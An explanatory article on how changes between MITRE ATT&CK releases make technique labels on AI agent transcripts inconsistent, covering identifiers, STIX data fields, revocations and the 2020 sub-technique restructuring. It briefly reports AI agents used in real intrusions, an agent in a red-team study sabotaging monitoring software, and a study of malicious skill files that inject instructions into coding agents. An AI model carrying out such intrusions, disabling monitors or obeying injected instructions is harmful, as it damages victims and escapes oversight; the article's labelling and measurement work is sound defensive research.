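# How changes between MITRE ATT&amp;CK versions make the labels on AI agent transcripts inconsistent

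## ATT&amp;CK identifiers and how they are used to label AI agent transcripts

MITRE ATT&CK is a free public catalogue of what intruders do when they break into computer systems and move around inside them. Each entry describes one kind of behaviour, such as guessing passwords or searching a disk for files, and has a short code that analysts can use to label what they observe. The MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains the catalogue mainly from published reports of real intrusions, so an entry normally describes something attackers have already done.

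MITRE began developing ATT&CK in 2013 for an internal project on detecting intruders already inside a Windows network, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The first public edition came out in May 2015 with 96 techniques (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018, *MITRE ATT&CK*, the catalogue's design document). MITRE later added coverage of other operating systems, cloud services, phones and industrial equipment. In February 2026, it announced an independent Advisory Council to support the programme's long-term upkeep (MITRE, 2026).

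Researchers now also use ATT&CK identifiers to label the work of AI agents, which are language models that run commands and use software tools over many steps. An agent's transcript records its messages, its commands and the output of its tools, and can run to thousands of lines. A list of identifiers is much shorter, and readers can compare it with lists from other agents or from human attackers.

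### Tactics, techniques and sub-techniques

ATT&CK describes an action at three levels of detail. The tactic is the action's goal, the technique is a way of reaching that goal, and the sub-technique is a more specific form of the technique. Tactics have identifiers such as TA0007, which stands for Discovery, the goal of learning about a system. A technique's identifier is a T followed by four digits, and a sub-technique's identifier adds a point and three more digits.

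When an intruder runs a script in PowerShell, the command shell and scripting language that comes with Windows, the tactic is Execution because the intruder wants to run their own code on the machine. The technique is Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059), which MITRE's *Command and Scripting Interpreter* (2017) defines as the abuse of programs that carry out commands and scripts, including PowerShell, Unix shells, Python and JavaScript. The sub-technique T1059.001 covers only PowerShell and has its own page, MITRE's *Command and Scripting Interpreter* (2020). MITRE created the T1059 entry in May 2017 and the T1059.001 entry in March 2020, the year it added sub-techniques to the catalogue.

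Every sub-technique has exactly one parent, so a labeler who assigns T1059.001 also assigns T1059. A labeler who wants to report tactics has to look them up in the catalogue, because the code does not identify them. A technique can belong to several tactics, and a sub-technique need not belong to all of its parent's tactics.

Strom and colleagues use the word "procedure" for the specific way an attacker carries out a technique. One procedure can involve several techniques. In their example, a group uses PowerShell to get inside another running program and take credentials from its memory. They count the use of PowerShell, Process Injection and a form of credential dumping as three behaviours. They say analysts should record a sub-technique when the evidence is specific enough to identify one and the technique when it is ambiguous, but should not record the same procedure at both levels.

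The catalogue already contains AI agent activity that fits this rule. One of its campaigns is a breach of Mexican government systems in which the attacker gave tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. MITRE lists the PowerShell payloads from that breach under T1059.001. The attacker also had Claude Code set up a remote connection. MITRE names no scripting language for that action and lists it under T1059 itself.

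Each entry has its own version number, which is easy to confuse with the catalogue's. T1059 is at version 2.7, for example, and T1059.001 is at 1.6. MITRE raises the first digit when it changes an entry's name or scope, and the second for smaller edits such as new examples or platforms. An entry that MITRE doesn't change keeps its number through several releases of the catalogue, so a reader can't tell from "T1059.001, version 1.6" which release a labeler used.

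### Domains and releases

MITRE divides ATT&CK into three domains, each with its own tactics and techniques. Enterprise covers company networks and cloud services, on systems such as Windows, macOS and Linux. Mobile covers Android and iOS devices. ICS covers industrial control systems, the equipment that runs plants and utilities. Most work on AI agents falls under Enterprise. Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) labelled a year of misuse of the company's models, and 99% of its observations fell under Enterprise and the rest under Mobile.

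MITRE has published a major ATT&CK release every April and October since 2021. Releases were less regular before that, with three in 2018 and three in 2019. According to MITRE's *Version History*, a major release raises the number before the point, and a minor release raises the number after it. Minor releases correct typos and data and usually add no new content. The April 2026 release, v19, was followed by two minor releases. The second, v19.2, came out in August, and MITRE's machine-readable *August 2026 Enterprise Updates* (2026) marks entries in it as patched.

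MITRE published the current release, v20, on 13 October 2026 and has since corrected it with v20.1. The Enterprise domain has changed as follows over the last three major releases.

| Release | Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v18 | 28 October 2025 | 14 | 216 | 475 |
| v19 | 28 April 2026 | 15 | 222 | 475 |
| v20 | 13 October 2026 | 15 | 227 | 479 |

The counts come from MITRE's release notes, published as *Updates* (2025) for v18, the April edition of *Updates* (2026) for v19, and the October edition of *Updates* (2026) for v20. The other two domains, Mobile and ICS, are much smaller. In v20, each has 12 tactics and 78 techniques, with 47 sub-techniques in Mobile and 26 in ICS.

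Totals like these are a poor measure of how much has changed. Enterprise had 475 sub-techniques in both v18 and v19, even though v19 withdrew some identifiers and added others.

### What labelling a transcript involves

Suppose a company hires testers to find out how far an AI agent could get inside its network. The invented log below has three actions, and the right-hand columns give the labels a careful labeler might choose from v20.

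| Action in the log | Identifier | Name | Tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent runs a PowerShell script that prints the machine's network settings. | T1059.001 | PowerShell | Execution |
| | T1016 | System Network Configuration Discovery | Discovery |
| The agent lists the folders in an employee's home directory. | T1083 | File and Directory Discovery | Discovery |
| The agent opens a spreadsheet of customer records on the machine and copies rows into its notes. | T1005 | Data from Local System | Collection |

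The labeler splits the log into actions, decides what each was for, and finds the ATT&CK entries whose definitions fit. The resulting labels are T1059.001, T1016, T1083 and T1005. The first action gets two identifiers because the agent ran a script and learned about the network, which ATT&CK describes separately. If the log had shown only that the agent "ran a script", with no sign of the language, the labeler would have had to use the more general T1059.

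The ATT&CK identifiers on a transcript describe what the agent did and do not prove an attack. Whether the agent should have done it is a separate judgement. Strom and colleagues point out, for example, that administrators look up network settings all the time; the catalogue includes this behaviour because intruders have used it too.

The labeler may be a person, a trained classifier or a language model, and the material is not always a transcript. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) describes a system that labels shell activity from events recorded in the operating system's kernel. These events include nothing like an agent's messages, in which the agent often states what it is trying to do. The system condenses the events into a graph and passes it to a language model, which proposes techniques. The paper tests seven models on 347 Linux scenarios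 from Atomic Red Team, an open library of small tests that each carry out one ATT&CK technique. The library also supplied the gold labels, the expert labels against which a labeler is scored. One measure was how often a model's first five answers included the correct label, at technique and at sub-technique level.

### Who uses the labels

Evaluators use ATT&CK identifiers to describe what an agent did in a test. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) set Claude Opus 4.6 to attack two simulated networks in the style of five known hacking groups, while a second AI agent defended. After each of the 20 experiments, they gave the raw logs to a language model and asked for a timeline, with techniques "mapped to MITRE ATT&CK where applicable". A human supervisor checked the result against the logs and corrected the labels. To measure how faithfully the agent had imitated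 each group, the researchers compared the final identifiers with the techniques that ATT&CK lists for that group. Their published prompt does not name an ATT&CK release.

A test can also come already labeled. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) examines what happens when a coding agent reads an instruction file written by an attacker. It takes the technique and tactic for each run from Atomic Red Team's index and reports how often attacks succeeded for each tactic. Against two agents, one running Gemini and the other Qwen, attacks succeeded less often for Exfiltration (67.2%) than for Collection (79.1%). Labeling runs this way doesn't require anyone to interpret a log, but the labels will be out of date if the index is.

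AI companies' threat teams label misuse by real attackers. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. For each account, they summarized the activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and mapped them to ATT&CK v18. The labels are used to calculate a risk score for each account, and Anthropic has used the results to extend the classifiers that detect dangerous use of its models. It also contributed part of the analysis to Verizon's annual report on data breaches.

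The same study found that ATT&CK v18 had no identifier for the way an agent chains techniques together. This chaining distinguished the account with the highest risk score, which belonged to a group that had Claude Code run long stretches of an espionage campaign with little human help. The account used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. MITRE has since added AI-focused techniques in v20.

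### Why a label needs a release

To interpret a label, a reader needs to know which ATT&CK release it came from. In a new release, MITRE may withdraw an identifier, move a behaviour to a new one, or keep the identifier and change what it covers. For example, MITRE has withdrawn the technique Scripting, and its page, *Scripting*, now directs readers to Command and Scripting Interpreter. A single paper can also mix identifiers from two releases. In their summary of results, Balassone and colleagues label the agents' sabotage of monitoring software T1562.001, which was valid in v18. In an appendix on the hacking group Sandworm, they list the same kind of behaviour, Disable or Modify Tools, as T1685, which replaced T1562.001 in v19. A program that compares the identifiers will count two techniques, though a reader who knows the history will recognise them as one. The paper is dated 8 June 2026,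 six weeks after v19 came out, which makes such a mixture likely. Guru and colleagues, who published the same month, stated that they had used v18, so a reader can tell that "all 14" tactics in their findings means all the tactics in v18, not the 15 in v19.

Labelers also disagree for reasons unrelated to ATT&CK releases. Strom and colleagues describe an intruder who deletes files, which counts as Indicator Removal if the aim is to avoid detection and Data Destruction if the aim is to do damage. Two people could label the same deletion in a transcript differently because the agent never made its purpose clear. They can go back to the evidence and discuss which label fits.

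Labelers who work from different releases may agree about what the agent did and why, but still write different codes. The release notes will help them reconcile the codes. They may also write the same code but mean different things by it, because MITRE changed the scope of the entry between their two releases. If both label the transcript again from a single release, any remaining difference is about the action itself or how to read the shared definition.

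## What a new ATT&CK release can do to an identifier

In a new ATT&CK release, MITRE can add, withdraw or reinstate an identifier. It can also rename the identifier's entry, change what the entry covers or move it to another tactic. A program can detect most of these changes from the catalogue's data files. But no program can reliably decide whether a reworded definition still covers the same behaviour, so a person has to read both wordings.

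### The data behind an identifier

MITRE publishes ATT&CK as web pages and as data in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard format for exchanging information about cyber threats. In the data, every technique and sub-technique is an object, a record with named fields. According to MITRE's *ATT&CK Specification Overview*, each object has two identifiers. The primary one is the STIX ID, which software uses to refer to the object. The ATT&CK identifier is an alias for human readers, which MITRE stores among the object's external references. For instance, the Mobile technique Abuse Accessibility Features has the ATT&CK identifier T1453 and the STIX ID `attack-pattern--2204c371-6100-4ae0-82f3-25c07c29772a`.

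Labelers write the short code, but MITRE can change that code while keeping the same object, so the STIX ID is a safer key for comparing releases. Names are even less reliable than short codes because different techniques can share one. Enterprise and Mobile both have a technique called Data from Local System, and a user asked MITRE why the two records had different fields. A MITRE employee replied in the GitHub thread *several Techniques in other matrices such as MOBILE are missing the 'x_mitre_is_subtechnique'* that they are separate techniques with different descriptions, short codes and STIX IDs.

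MITRE's *Technique Schema* lists the fields of a technique object. These matter most for tracking changes:

- `name` and `description` hold the title and the definition.
- `kill_chain_phases` holds the tactics.
- `revoked` marks an entry that MITRE has replaced with another.
- `x_mitre_deprecated` marks an entry that MITRE has withdrawn without a formal replacement.
- `x_mitre_version` holds the entry's own version number.
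- `modified` holds the time of the latest edit.

The two withdrawal fields are optional, so a program should read a missing one as "no". MITRE records the replacement for a revoked entry in a separate relationship object of type `revoked-by`, which points from the old entry to the new one. Both entries must be the same type of object, according to lmodel, an independent restatement of MITRE's schema. Techniques and sub-techniques both have the type `attack-pattern`, so a sub-technique can replace a technique.

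A program that has the data for two releases can match objects by STIX ID and look for the following signs.

| Change | What the program finds | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | A STIX ID that the older data lacks | Which older labels the new entry should replace |
| Renaming | The same STIX ID with a different name | Whether the meaning changed too |
| Scope change | An edited description, often with a higher major version | Whether older labels fit the new definition |
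| Move to another tactic | Different tactics in `kill_chain_phases` | Whether a goal recorded with an older label still fits |
| Revocation | `revoked` set to true, and a `revoked-by` link | Whether the successor covers the same behaviour |
| Deprecation | `x_mitre_deprecated` set to true, and no link | Whether the description suggests a replacement |
| Deletion | A STIX ID that the newer data lacks | What, if anything, took the entry's place |
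| Restoration | A withdrawal mark in the older data but not in the newer | Whether the definition is the same as before |

### The renumbering of October 2018

MITRE has also changed identifiers without withdrawing the entries behind them. Until October 2018, the Mobile domain and PRE-ATT&CK, a separate domain for what attackers do before a break-in, each had their own numbering. MOB-T1016 was the identifier for a Mobile technique, reading sensitive data in a phone's logs. In Enterprise, T1016 was and still is System Network Configuration Discovery. Anyone who dropped the prefix would have confused the two.

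In v3, MITRE converted all Mobile and PRE-ATT&CK technique codes to the T#### scheme that Enterprise already used. It listed no other changes to PRE-ATT&CK techniques, so labels in that domain went out of date even though the behaviours they described had not changed. MITRE redirected web links that contained the old codes but could not update labels in other people's files. It told users of ATT&CK Navigator, its tool for marking techniques on a chart of the catalogue, to update their saved charts.

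MITRE added the old codes to the renumbered objects in a separate field, according to its *Archived Changelog*, and the current schema still has that field, `x_mitre_old_attack_id`. A program can therefore translate a Mobile label from before the renumbering by looking up the old code. PRE-ATT&CK labels need a further step, because MITRE deprecated that whole domain in v8, two years after the renumbering, and moved its content to two new Enterprise tactics.

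Tactics received their TA#### identifiers in the same release, so a set of labels that contains TA0007 must have been created or updated in October 2018 or later.

### Version numbers for single entries

Version numbers for individual entries, such as 2.7 for T1059, also began with v3, and every technique started at 1.0. Under MITRE's rule, a technique's major number rises when its name or scope changes, and its scope changes when a new definition broadens or focuses the technique. MITRE did not say which number should rise when a technique moves to another tactic.

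A program can find the release in a separate "collection" object, which MITRE added in 2021 to the data in the newer STIX 2.1 format.

Every object also has an `x_mitre_attack_spec_version` number, which is easy to mistake for the release number. MITRE's *ATT&CK Versioning* explains that it refers to the format of the data, not its content. MITRE introduced format 3.2.0 with v14 and did not change the format in v15, v16 or v17, so "3.2.0" cannot distinguish those four releases.

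MITRE now describes the major number more loosely than it did in 2018. *Versioning Philosophy*, which MITRE marks as a work in progress, uses the major number for substantial changes that affect how analysts interpret an entry, which may include new relationships or revised metadata. Under the 2018 rule, metadata changes raised only the minor number. A jump from 1.4 to 2.0 is therefore a good reason to read the entry's old and new definitions, but it doesn't prove that the scope changed.

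Some edits don't change an entry's version number. MITRE's *ATT&CK Changes Between v16.0 and v16.1* lists a patch that added the missing word "Retrieved" to a reference in T1590.002, the sub-technique for gathering information about a victim's DNS records. The version stayed at 1.2, and only the `modified` date recorded the edit. The sample program in *Versioning Philosophy* finds updates by comparing STIX IDs and version numbers, so it would miss this patch. Missing it does no harm to a labeler, but a program that checks labels should read the withdrawal fields and tactics directly instead of relying on the version number.

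### Additions

New entries normally start at version 1.0. MITRE's *ATT&CK Changes Between v13.1 and v14.0* lists Log Enumeration (T1654), Impersonation (T1656) and Financial Theft (T1657) among the new entries in v14, from October 2023. A program can list such additions with certainty, but it can't determine which older labels they affect.

Suppose an AI agent reads a server's logs to find out who has been signing in. A labeler using v14 can choose Log Enumeration, which v13 did not include. A labeler using v13 might have chosen Account Discovery instead, since the agent was looking for user accounts. Account Discovery remains valid in v14, so it has no withdrawal mark to show that the older label needs review. Someone would have to reread the transcript to update it.

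MITRE sometimes explains in a new entry's description how it differs from an older one. Content Injection (T1659), also new in v14, covers attackers who insert malicious content into a victim's internet traffic. MITRE describes it as similar to but distinct from Adversary-in-the-Middle, which it limits to activity inside a company's own environment. A labeler who knows only the two names would probably miss the difference.

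Additions usually arrive in major releases, with at least one large exception. In April 2022, MITRE published v11 with sub-techniques for Mobile in beta and kept the v10 version of the Mobile domain as the official one. The changelog for the minor release v11.3 lists dozens of Mobile techniques at version 1.0, including new entries for abusing command interpreters and locking users out of their phones, so a Mobile label from 2022 needs a more precise version number than "v11".

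### New names and new scopes

Changing only a technique's name does little harm to labels. In the GitHub thread, MITRE's staff listed a Mobile technique as "Deliver Malicious App via Other Means", and its name now uses "Application" instead of "App". A program would treat these as two techniques only if it matched labels by name rather than by code or STIX ID.

A new name is harder to deal with when the scope changes too. In v12, MITRE renamed T1070, which covers removing traces of an intrusion, from Indicator Removal on Host to Indicator Removal, and changed its scope to better reflect what attackers do in cloud environments. If an agent deletes records of its activity from a cloud service, a labeler using v12 has a clear reason to choose T1070, but one using v11 might decide that "on Host" rules it out. Because T1070 is valid in both releases, a check for withdrawn identifiers won't flag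 either labeler's work.

T1574.001 changed more. This sub-technique concerns DLLs, the shared code libraries that Windows programs load when they run. Before v17, it was called DLL Search Order Hijacking and covered abuse of the order in which Windows looks for a library. A neighbouring sub-technique, T1574.002, covered side-loading, in which an attacker uses a legitimate program to load a malicious library. Robertson and Pennington, who announced v17 for MITRE, wrote that the two had overlapped and that people often confused them. MITRE therefore merged T1574.002 into T1574.001 and shortened the name to DLL. The current definition, in MITRE's *Hijack Execution Flow*, includes side-loading, search-order hijacking and a third method, phantom DLL hijacking.

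The ATT&CK data marks T1574.002 as revoked, so a program can find the labels that used it. T1574.001 has no such mark, although its meaning is narrower in v16 than in v17. To count how often agents used side-loading, an analyst can count T1574.002 labels in the older transcripts but has to reread the newer ones.

Most edits to definitions are much smaller. In a comparison of v18 and v19 published by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group affiliated with MITRE, a passage on phishing by phone changes "website" to "websites" and "could" to "may". A program that looks for changed descriptions will flag this passage along with real changes of scope. A reader can see in a few seconds that the meaning is the same, but someone has to check every definition the program flags.

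### Moves to another tactic

When MITRE moves a technique to another tactic, the technique's identifier stays the same. T1564.008, a way to hide traces of an attack, belonged to Defense Evasion until MITRE split that tactic in v19. In the v19.2 data, MITRE lists it under Stealth. Labels that record only T1564.008 need no correction, but those that also record Defense Evasion no longer match the catalogue.

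Moves can also affect a whole domain at once. In v3, MITRE reduced a separate Mobile matrix for gaining access to a device to a single tactic, Initial Access, to match the layout of Enterprise. It also sorted the techniques carried out through the network into two other tactics.

A program can detect all such moves by comparing the complete lists of tactics. In v19.2, for example, T1546 belongs to both Privilege Escalation and Persistence. A program that reads only the first tactic in each list could miss a change to the second, or report a move when MITRE only changed their order.

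### Revocation

Revocation is the easiest kind of withdrawal to handle because a revoked entry has a named successor, but the successor may be at a different level of the catalogue. In v11, MITRE replaced the sub-technique Plist Modification (T1547.011), which concerns settings files on Apple systems, with a full technique, Plist File Modification (T1647). A study that reports only techniques will therefore count the same action under the old parent technique, Boot or Logon Autostart Execution (T1547), before the change and under T1647 after it.

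MITRE did the opposite in the ICS domain in v19, when it revoked nine techniques and named a sub-technique as the successor of each. For example, System Firmware became Modify Firmware: System Firmware, and Default Credentials became Insecure Credentials: Default Credentials. The nine successors belong to five parent techniques. The number of ICS techniques fell from 83 to 79, which is consistent with MITRE removing nine techniques and adding five.

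Some revocations lose detail. In v11, MITRE merged At (Linux), T1053.001, into At, T1053.002, both of which cover a tool for scheduling tasks. Following the `revoked-by` link replaces the old label with a valid one, but the new label doesn't specify Linux, and no link leads from T1053.002 back to the narrower entry. A study that needs this detail can't rely on such links alone to translate its labels.

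### Deprecation and deletion

Some deprecated entries have replacements, although MITRE defines deprecated entries as "no longer in use, and not replaced". MITRE's notes for March 2020, which accompanied the beta of sub-techniques, give reasons for deprecating ten Enterprise techniques. MITRE deprecated five of them, including Hypervisor and Shared Webroot, mainly because it had not seen attackers use them. It deprecated two more because other entries already covered the behaviour. One was Graphical User Interface, which MITRE considered implied by the use of remote desktop tools.

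MITRE split the other three into sub-techniques. Scripting, for example, became separate entries for Bash, VBScript and Python under Command and Scripting Interpreter. Anyone who reads the notes can identify the replacements, but a program can't find them through `revoked-by` links because the deprecated entries don't have any. MITRE reassigned its own examples of Scripting to the new entries. Anyone with an old Scripting label has to do the same, checking the transcript for the language the agent used.

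Since v7, MITRE has usually put the reason for a deprecation in the first paragraph of the entry's description. A program can collect these paragraphs, and a person can then look for a suitable replacement. Withdrawn PRE-ATT&CK entries have similar text that points readers to Enterprise.

A deprecated entry stays in the data and is marked as deprecated, but a deleted entry is removed, so a program can detect the deletion only by comparing the file with an older one. Deletions are rare. In March 2020, MITRE deleted 16 old mitigations, which are entries for defensive measures, such as Input Capture Mitigation. Mitigations don't label attackers' actions, so their loss doesn't affect transcripts. MITRE's v6 notes list "No changes" under deleted Enterprise techniques. A technique code missing from a release's data is more likely to be mistyped, invented, or taken from another domain or a later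 release than to have been deleted.

### Restored techniques

MITRE can restore a technique after withdrawing it. Abuse Accessibility Features (T1453) covers attackers who misuse the functions that help disabled people operate Android phones. MITRE deprecated it in v7, as SecurityWeek reported, and restored it in v18, so the code was out of date only from v7 to v17.

MITRE appears to have reused the old object. The current entry, MITRE's *Abuse Accessibility Features* (2017), has the same creation date, 25 October 2017, as the one in the GitHub list. That list includes edits as late as 23 October 2020, three months after v7 came out, so the deprecated object had stayed in the data.

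The definition of T1453 may differ from its earlier one. The entry is now at version 3.0, and every entry started at 1.0 in 2018, so MITRE has made major revisions since then. The current text also overlaps with Keylogging, because both entries describe malware that uses accessibility functions to record what a person types. A labeler using v17 could choose only Keylogging for that action, while one using v18 has to consider both.

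In v20, MITRE restored a second Mobile technique, Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means (T1476), which was last in v11. It covers getting a malicious app onto a phone without using an authorised app store, for example through a link in a text message. MITRE's *Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means* (2018) is now at version 2.0 and keeps its original creation date.

The restoration of T1476 is easy to miss in a changelog because MITRE counts an entry as new only if it is absent from the older data, and deprecated entries remain in that data. The v20 notes have no heading for new Mobile techniques, only for major version changes and patches, yet the number of Mobile techniques rose from 77 to 78. A program that updates its list of valid codes only from the "new" entries would omit T1476. A labelling tool with a permanent list of withdrawn codes would wrongly reject T1476 as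 out of date in v20.

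## The 2020 introduction of sub-techniques

In 2020, MITRE reorganised the whole Enterprise domain by adding sub-techniques, and the new structure became official in July with v7. In its release notes, MITRE (2020) counted 156 techniques, down from 266, and 272 sub-techniques. The change made many existing labels out of date and slightly altered the meaning of others that stayed valid.

### Why MITRE restructured the catalogue

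Before v7, a label could name a tactic and a technique but nothing more specific. Strom and colleagues write that some techniques had become very broad while others described one narrow behaviour. The list had also grown so long that it was hard to display, and users struggled to see what some entries were for.

Donohue, Nickels and Graeber of Red Canary, a security company that monitors its customers' computers for intruders, give an example of each extreme in *Remapping Red Canary with ATT&CK sub-techniques*. DLL Search Order Hijacking was one narrowly defined trick, while Process Injection covered many different ways of running code inside another program.

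Some techniques were also narrower versions of others. Process Hollowing is a form of process injection, for example, but v6 listed it as a separate technique with an unrelated code. Two labelers could therefore give the same action different codes, and a program comparing the codes would find no overlap. In v7, Process Hollowing became a sub-technique of Process Injection, so the two codes share their first five characters. An analyst at the security company Tripwire had criticised the uneven levels of detail a year earlier, and in *MITRE ATT&CK July 2020 Update* (2020) called sub-techniques a natural solution.

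MITRE wanted techniques to be similarly broad and few enough to manage. It also wanted to be able to add detail later without changing the techniques themselves. The number of techniques has since risen back to 227 in v20, according to MITRE, partly because v8 added material from another domain.

Not every technique has sub-techniques. Strom and colleagues mention Two-Factor Authentication Interception, which they could not divide naturally. A label without the three extra digits may therefore be as specific as the catalogue allows, so it doesn't prove that the labeler used an old release or was unsure.

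### The beta and the official release

MITRE published the new structure as a beta in March 2020, on a site separate from the official one. It planned to keep the sites separate for about three months so that users could comment and prepare. The beta had the same 156 techniques as the final version but only 260 sub-techniques. According to MITRE, v6 was the official release from 24 October 2019 to 7 July 2020.

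For about four months, a careful labeler could have used either the old structure or the new one with sub-techniques. An entry's creation date doesn't show which structure was official. MITRE dates the PowerShell sub-technique to 9 March 2020 but didn't include it in an official release until 8 July.

The beta also mistakenly changed the code for Indicator Removal on Host from T1070 to T1551, and the code for Traffic Signaling from T1205 to T1545. MITRE restored both old codes in v7 and renumbered their sub-techniques to match. Someone who knows only the official releases might take T1551 in an old file for a typo, when the labeler had copied it correctly from the beta.

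Another correction affected Commonly Used Port, a technique that covered attackers who communicated over the usual ports (the numbered channels that programs use for network traffic). In the beta, MITRE had revoked the technique and named Non-Standard Port (T1571) as its successor. A program that followed this link would have changed "used a common port" to "used an unusual port". In v7, MITRE deprecated Commonly Used Port instead, which removed the link.

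### What happened to the old techniques

Tripwire's analyst sorted the old techniques into four groups: those that remained techniques, those that became sub-techniques, those that merged with other entries, and those that were deprecated. Some techniques were also split, and one part could keep the old code.

| Change | In v6 | In v7 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | System Network Configuration Discovery (T1016) | The same name and code |
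| Turned into a sub-technique | PowerShell (T1086) | PowerShell (T1059.001) |
| Merged | New Service (T1050) and Modify Existing Service (T1031) | Windows Service (T1543.003) |
| Split | Remote File Copy (T1105) | Ingress Tool Transfer (T1105) and Lateral Tool Transfer (T1570) |
| Deprecated | Commonly Used Port (T1043) | No formal successor |
| Deprecated | Graphical User Interface (T1061) | No formal successor |

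PowerShell is the simplest case to translate. MITRE created a new object for the sub-technique, T1059.001, and revoked the old one. The copy of the ATT&CK data published by the security company Glexia shows the link between them. A program can follow this link without losing information, because both entries cover the same behaviour.

The change to T1059 is more troublesome. T1059 was called Command-Line Interface in v6. In v7, MITRE renamed it Command and Scripting Interpreter and made it the parent of PowerShell, Python and several other languages. A transcript of an agent using PowerShell and a Unix shell would be labeled with two techniques in v6, T1086 and T1059, but with only one in v7, T1059, and two of its sub-techniques.

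Windows services are programs that run in the background. An intruder can create a new service or change an existing one, and ATT&CK v6 had a separate technique for each. Both old codes map to T1543.003 (Windows Service), so a program can update the labels automatically. But the new label doesn't show whether the agent created a service or changed one, so an analyst who needs to know has to keep the old label or return to the transcript.

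Remote File Copy (T1105) covered both bringing files in from outside and copying them between machines on the victim's network. MITRE moved copying within the network to a separate technique, Lateral Tool Transfer. It kept the code T1105 for bringing files in from outside and renamed that technique Ingress Tool Transfer.

If an AI agent copies a program from one office computer to another, a labeler using v6 would write T1105 and one using v7 would write T1570. Checking the v6 label against v7's list of techniques would not reveal the problem, because T1105 is still valid even though it now describes a file arriving from outside the network. Someone has to reread the transcripts to find which labels need to change.

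MITRE deprecated 11 Enterprise techniques in v7, the ten from the beta plus Commonly Used Port. It considered Commonly Used Port redundant because the technique also described most harmless network traffic. On the *Commonly Used Port* page, MITRE now tells readers to use Non-Standard Port "where appropriate". Non-Standard Port would not be appropriate for an agent that sent web traffic over the normal web port.

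MITRE uses the same wording in the notice on its *Graphical User Interface* page to suggest Remote Services. That label fits an agent that logged in to another computer and worked through its desktop, but not one that clicked through windows on the machine where it was already running.

MITRE found that its own examples of attackers using Multiband Communication, another of the 11, did not fit the idea behind the technique. Old labels for this technique may therefore have been wrong even under the release they came from, and may need checking against the actions they describe.

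### How many techniques changed in each way

MITRE's v7 notes give a short reason for most new entries but no totals for each kind of change. They describe 46 of the new sub-techniques as existing techniques that had become sub-techniques. The real number is higher, because the 46 don't include cases such as DLL Search Order Hijacking, which was a technique in v6 and became a sub-technique of Hijack Execution Flow. The 46 also don't match old techniques one to one, since Windows Service replaced two.

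The notes also describe at least 25 new techniques that MITRE created to group similar behaviours, such as Phishing, Impair Defenses and Hijack Execution Flow. According to Tripwire, Hijack Execution Flow alone had 11 sub-techniques. Grouping behaviours under these new parent techniques allowed the number of techniques to fall by 110 while the catalogue became more detailed. The number of Enterprise entries a labeler could choose from, counting both techniques and sub-techniques, rose from 266 to 428.

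MITRE drew many of the other sub-techniques from the descriptions of techniques it kept. The old definition of Brute Force covered several ways of finding a password, and in v7 MITRE gave guessing, cracking and spraying (trying a few common passwords on many accounts) their own codes. MITRE also kept Account Discovery and gave it four sub-techniques, for local, domain, email and cloud accounts. Old labels for such techniques are still correct in v7 but less specific than they could be.

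### The crosswalk and its limits

To help users convert their labels, MITRE published a crosswalk, a JSON file that mapped the old techniques to the new structure. Donohue and colleagues wrote a script that used the crosswalk to report how many of the techniques they used were changing. They then extended the script to replace old codes wherever one old technique matched one new entry.

The script could not choose between several sub-techniques. MITRE's notes list 11 under Process Injection and describe eight of them as split from the old, general definition. A test labeled Process Injection could belong to any of these, so someone had to read each test to see which method it used.

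Sometimes a person had to choose the new label even though the old technique was quite specific. MITRE split Local Job Scheduling, which covered scheduling programs to run at set times on Unix-like systems, into At (Linux) and Cron, named after two scheduling tools. Anyone converting an old label had to find out which tool the attacker used. If it was At, the label changed again with the v11 merger.

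Even when an old technique has only one matching entry in the new version, converting to it can make some labels wrong. API Hooking, which covered intercepting the calls that programs make to the operating system, became Credential API Hooking, a sub-technique of Input Capture. MITRE also narrowed it to credential theft because attackers in its examples had used it for that. If an agent intercepted calls for another purpose, automatic conversion would label the behavior as credential theft. A reviewer who checked only the labels that the script had failed to convert would miss the error.

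Older software could also misread the new codes. A program that searched text for a T and four digits would find T1059 inside T1059.001 and drop the ".001". According to MITRE, a sub-technique has the field `x_mitre_is_subtechnique` set to true in its data, and a relationship of type `subtechnique-of` connects it to its parent. Programs written for v6 needed updates to read both before they could fully use the new structure.

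### Red Canary's remapping

Red Canary had to convert more than 1,000 detection analytics, which are rules for detecting suspicious activity on customers' machines, and Atomic Red Team, a collection of several hundred tests filed by technique. Donohue and colleagues began by listing everywhere the company used ATT&CK, which also included its reports and teaching material.

Red Canary divided the work of applying the new definitions among its detection engineering, intelligence and research teams, which saved time "possibly at the expense of consistency". A few people would probably have applied the definitions more consistently but taken longer. Red Canary recommends a style guide and a second review for others who use a large team, and suggests giving a smaller collection to one person.

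The script handled the one-to-one changes, and people then reviewed everything, including what the script had converted. The tests needed a full manual review partly because many contained technique codes in several places, and the script could not reliably update them all. Reviewers also corrected typos and removed duplicate tests.

The review raised the question of whether the analytics' original labels had been right. Red Canary assigned techniques when it wrote a rule, before the rule had caught anything. For example, a rule that looked for Microsoft Word starting PowerShell and connecting to an outside address might get the labels PowerShell and Spearphishing Attachment. Some rules caught behaviour that their writers had not expected. The review concluded that analysts should ideally choose the label after investigating an incident, at least when a rule is ambiguous.

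Red Canary judged that its analytics were labeled much more consistently after the conversion. It doesn't report how long the work took, how often reviewers disagreed or how many labels changed, so we can't tell from its account how much the larger team reduced consistency. Red Canary did reconsider old decisions while translating them. Labels from before and after the conversion may therefore differ because MITRE changed an entry or because Red Canary changed its mind, and comparing the codes doesn't reveal which.

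The introduction of sub-techniques affects AI studies that take their gold labels from the Atomic Red Team library. When the library's maintainers moved a process injection test to a sub-technique's folder, they also changed the label that later studies would treat as correct. Researchers who use the library need to record which copy they downloaded, along with the ATT&CK release.

### PRE-ATT&CK moves into Enterprise

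MITRE released v8 on 27 October 2020, three months after v7. It moved the content of PRE-ATT&CK, the domain for activity before a break-in, into Enterprise as two new tactics, Reconnaissance and Resource Development, raising the number of Enterprise tactics from 12 to 14.

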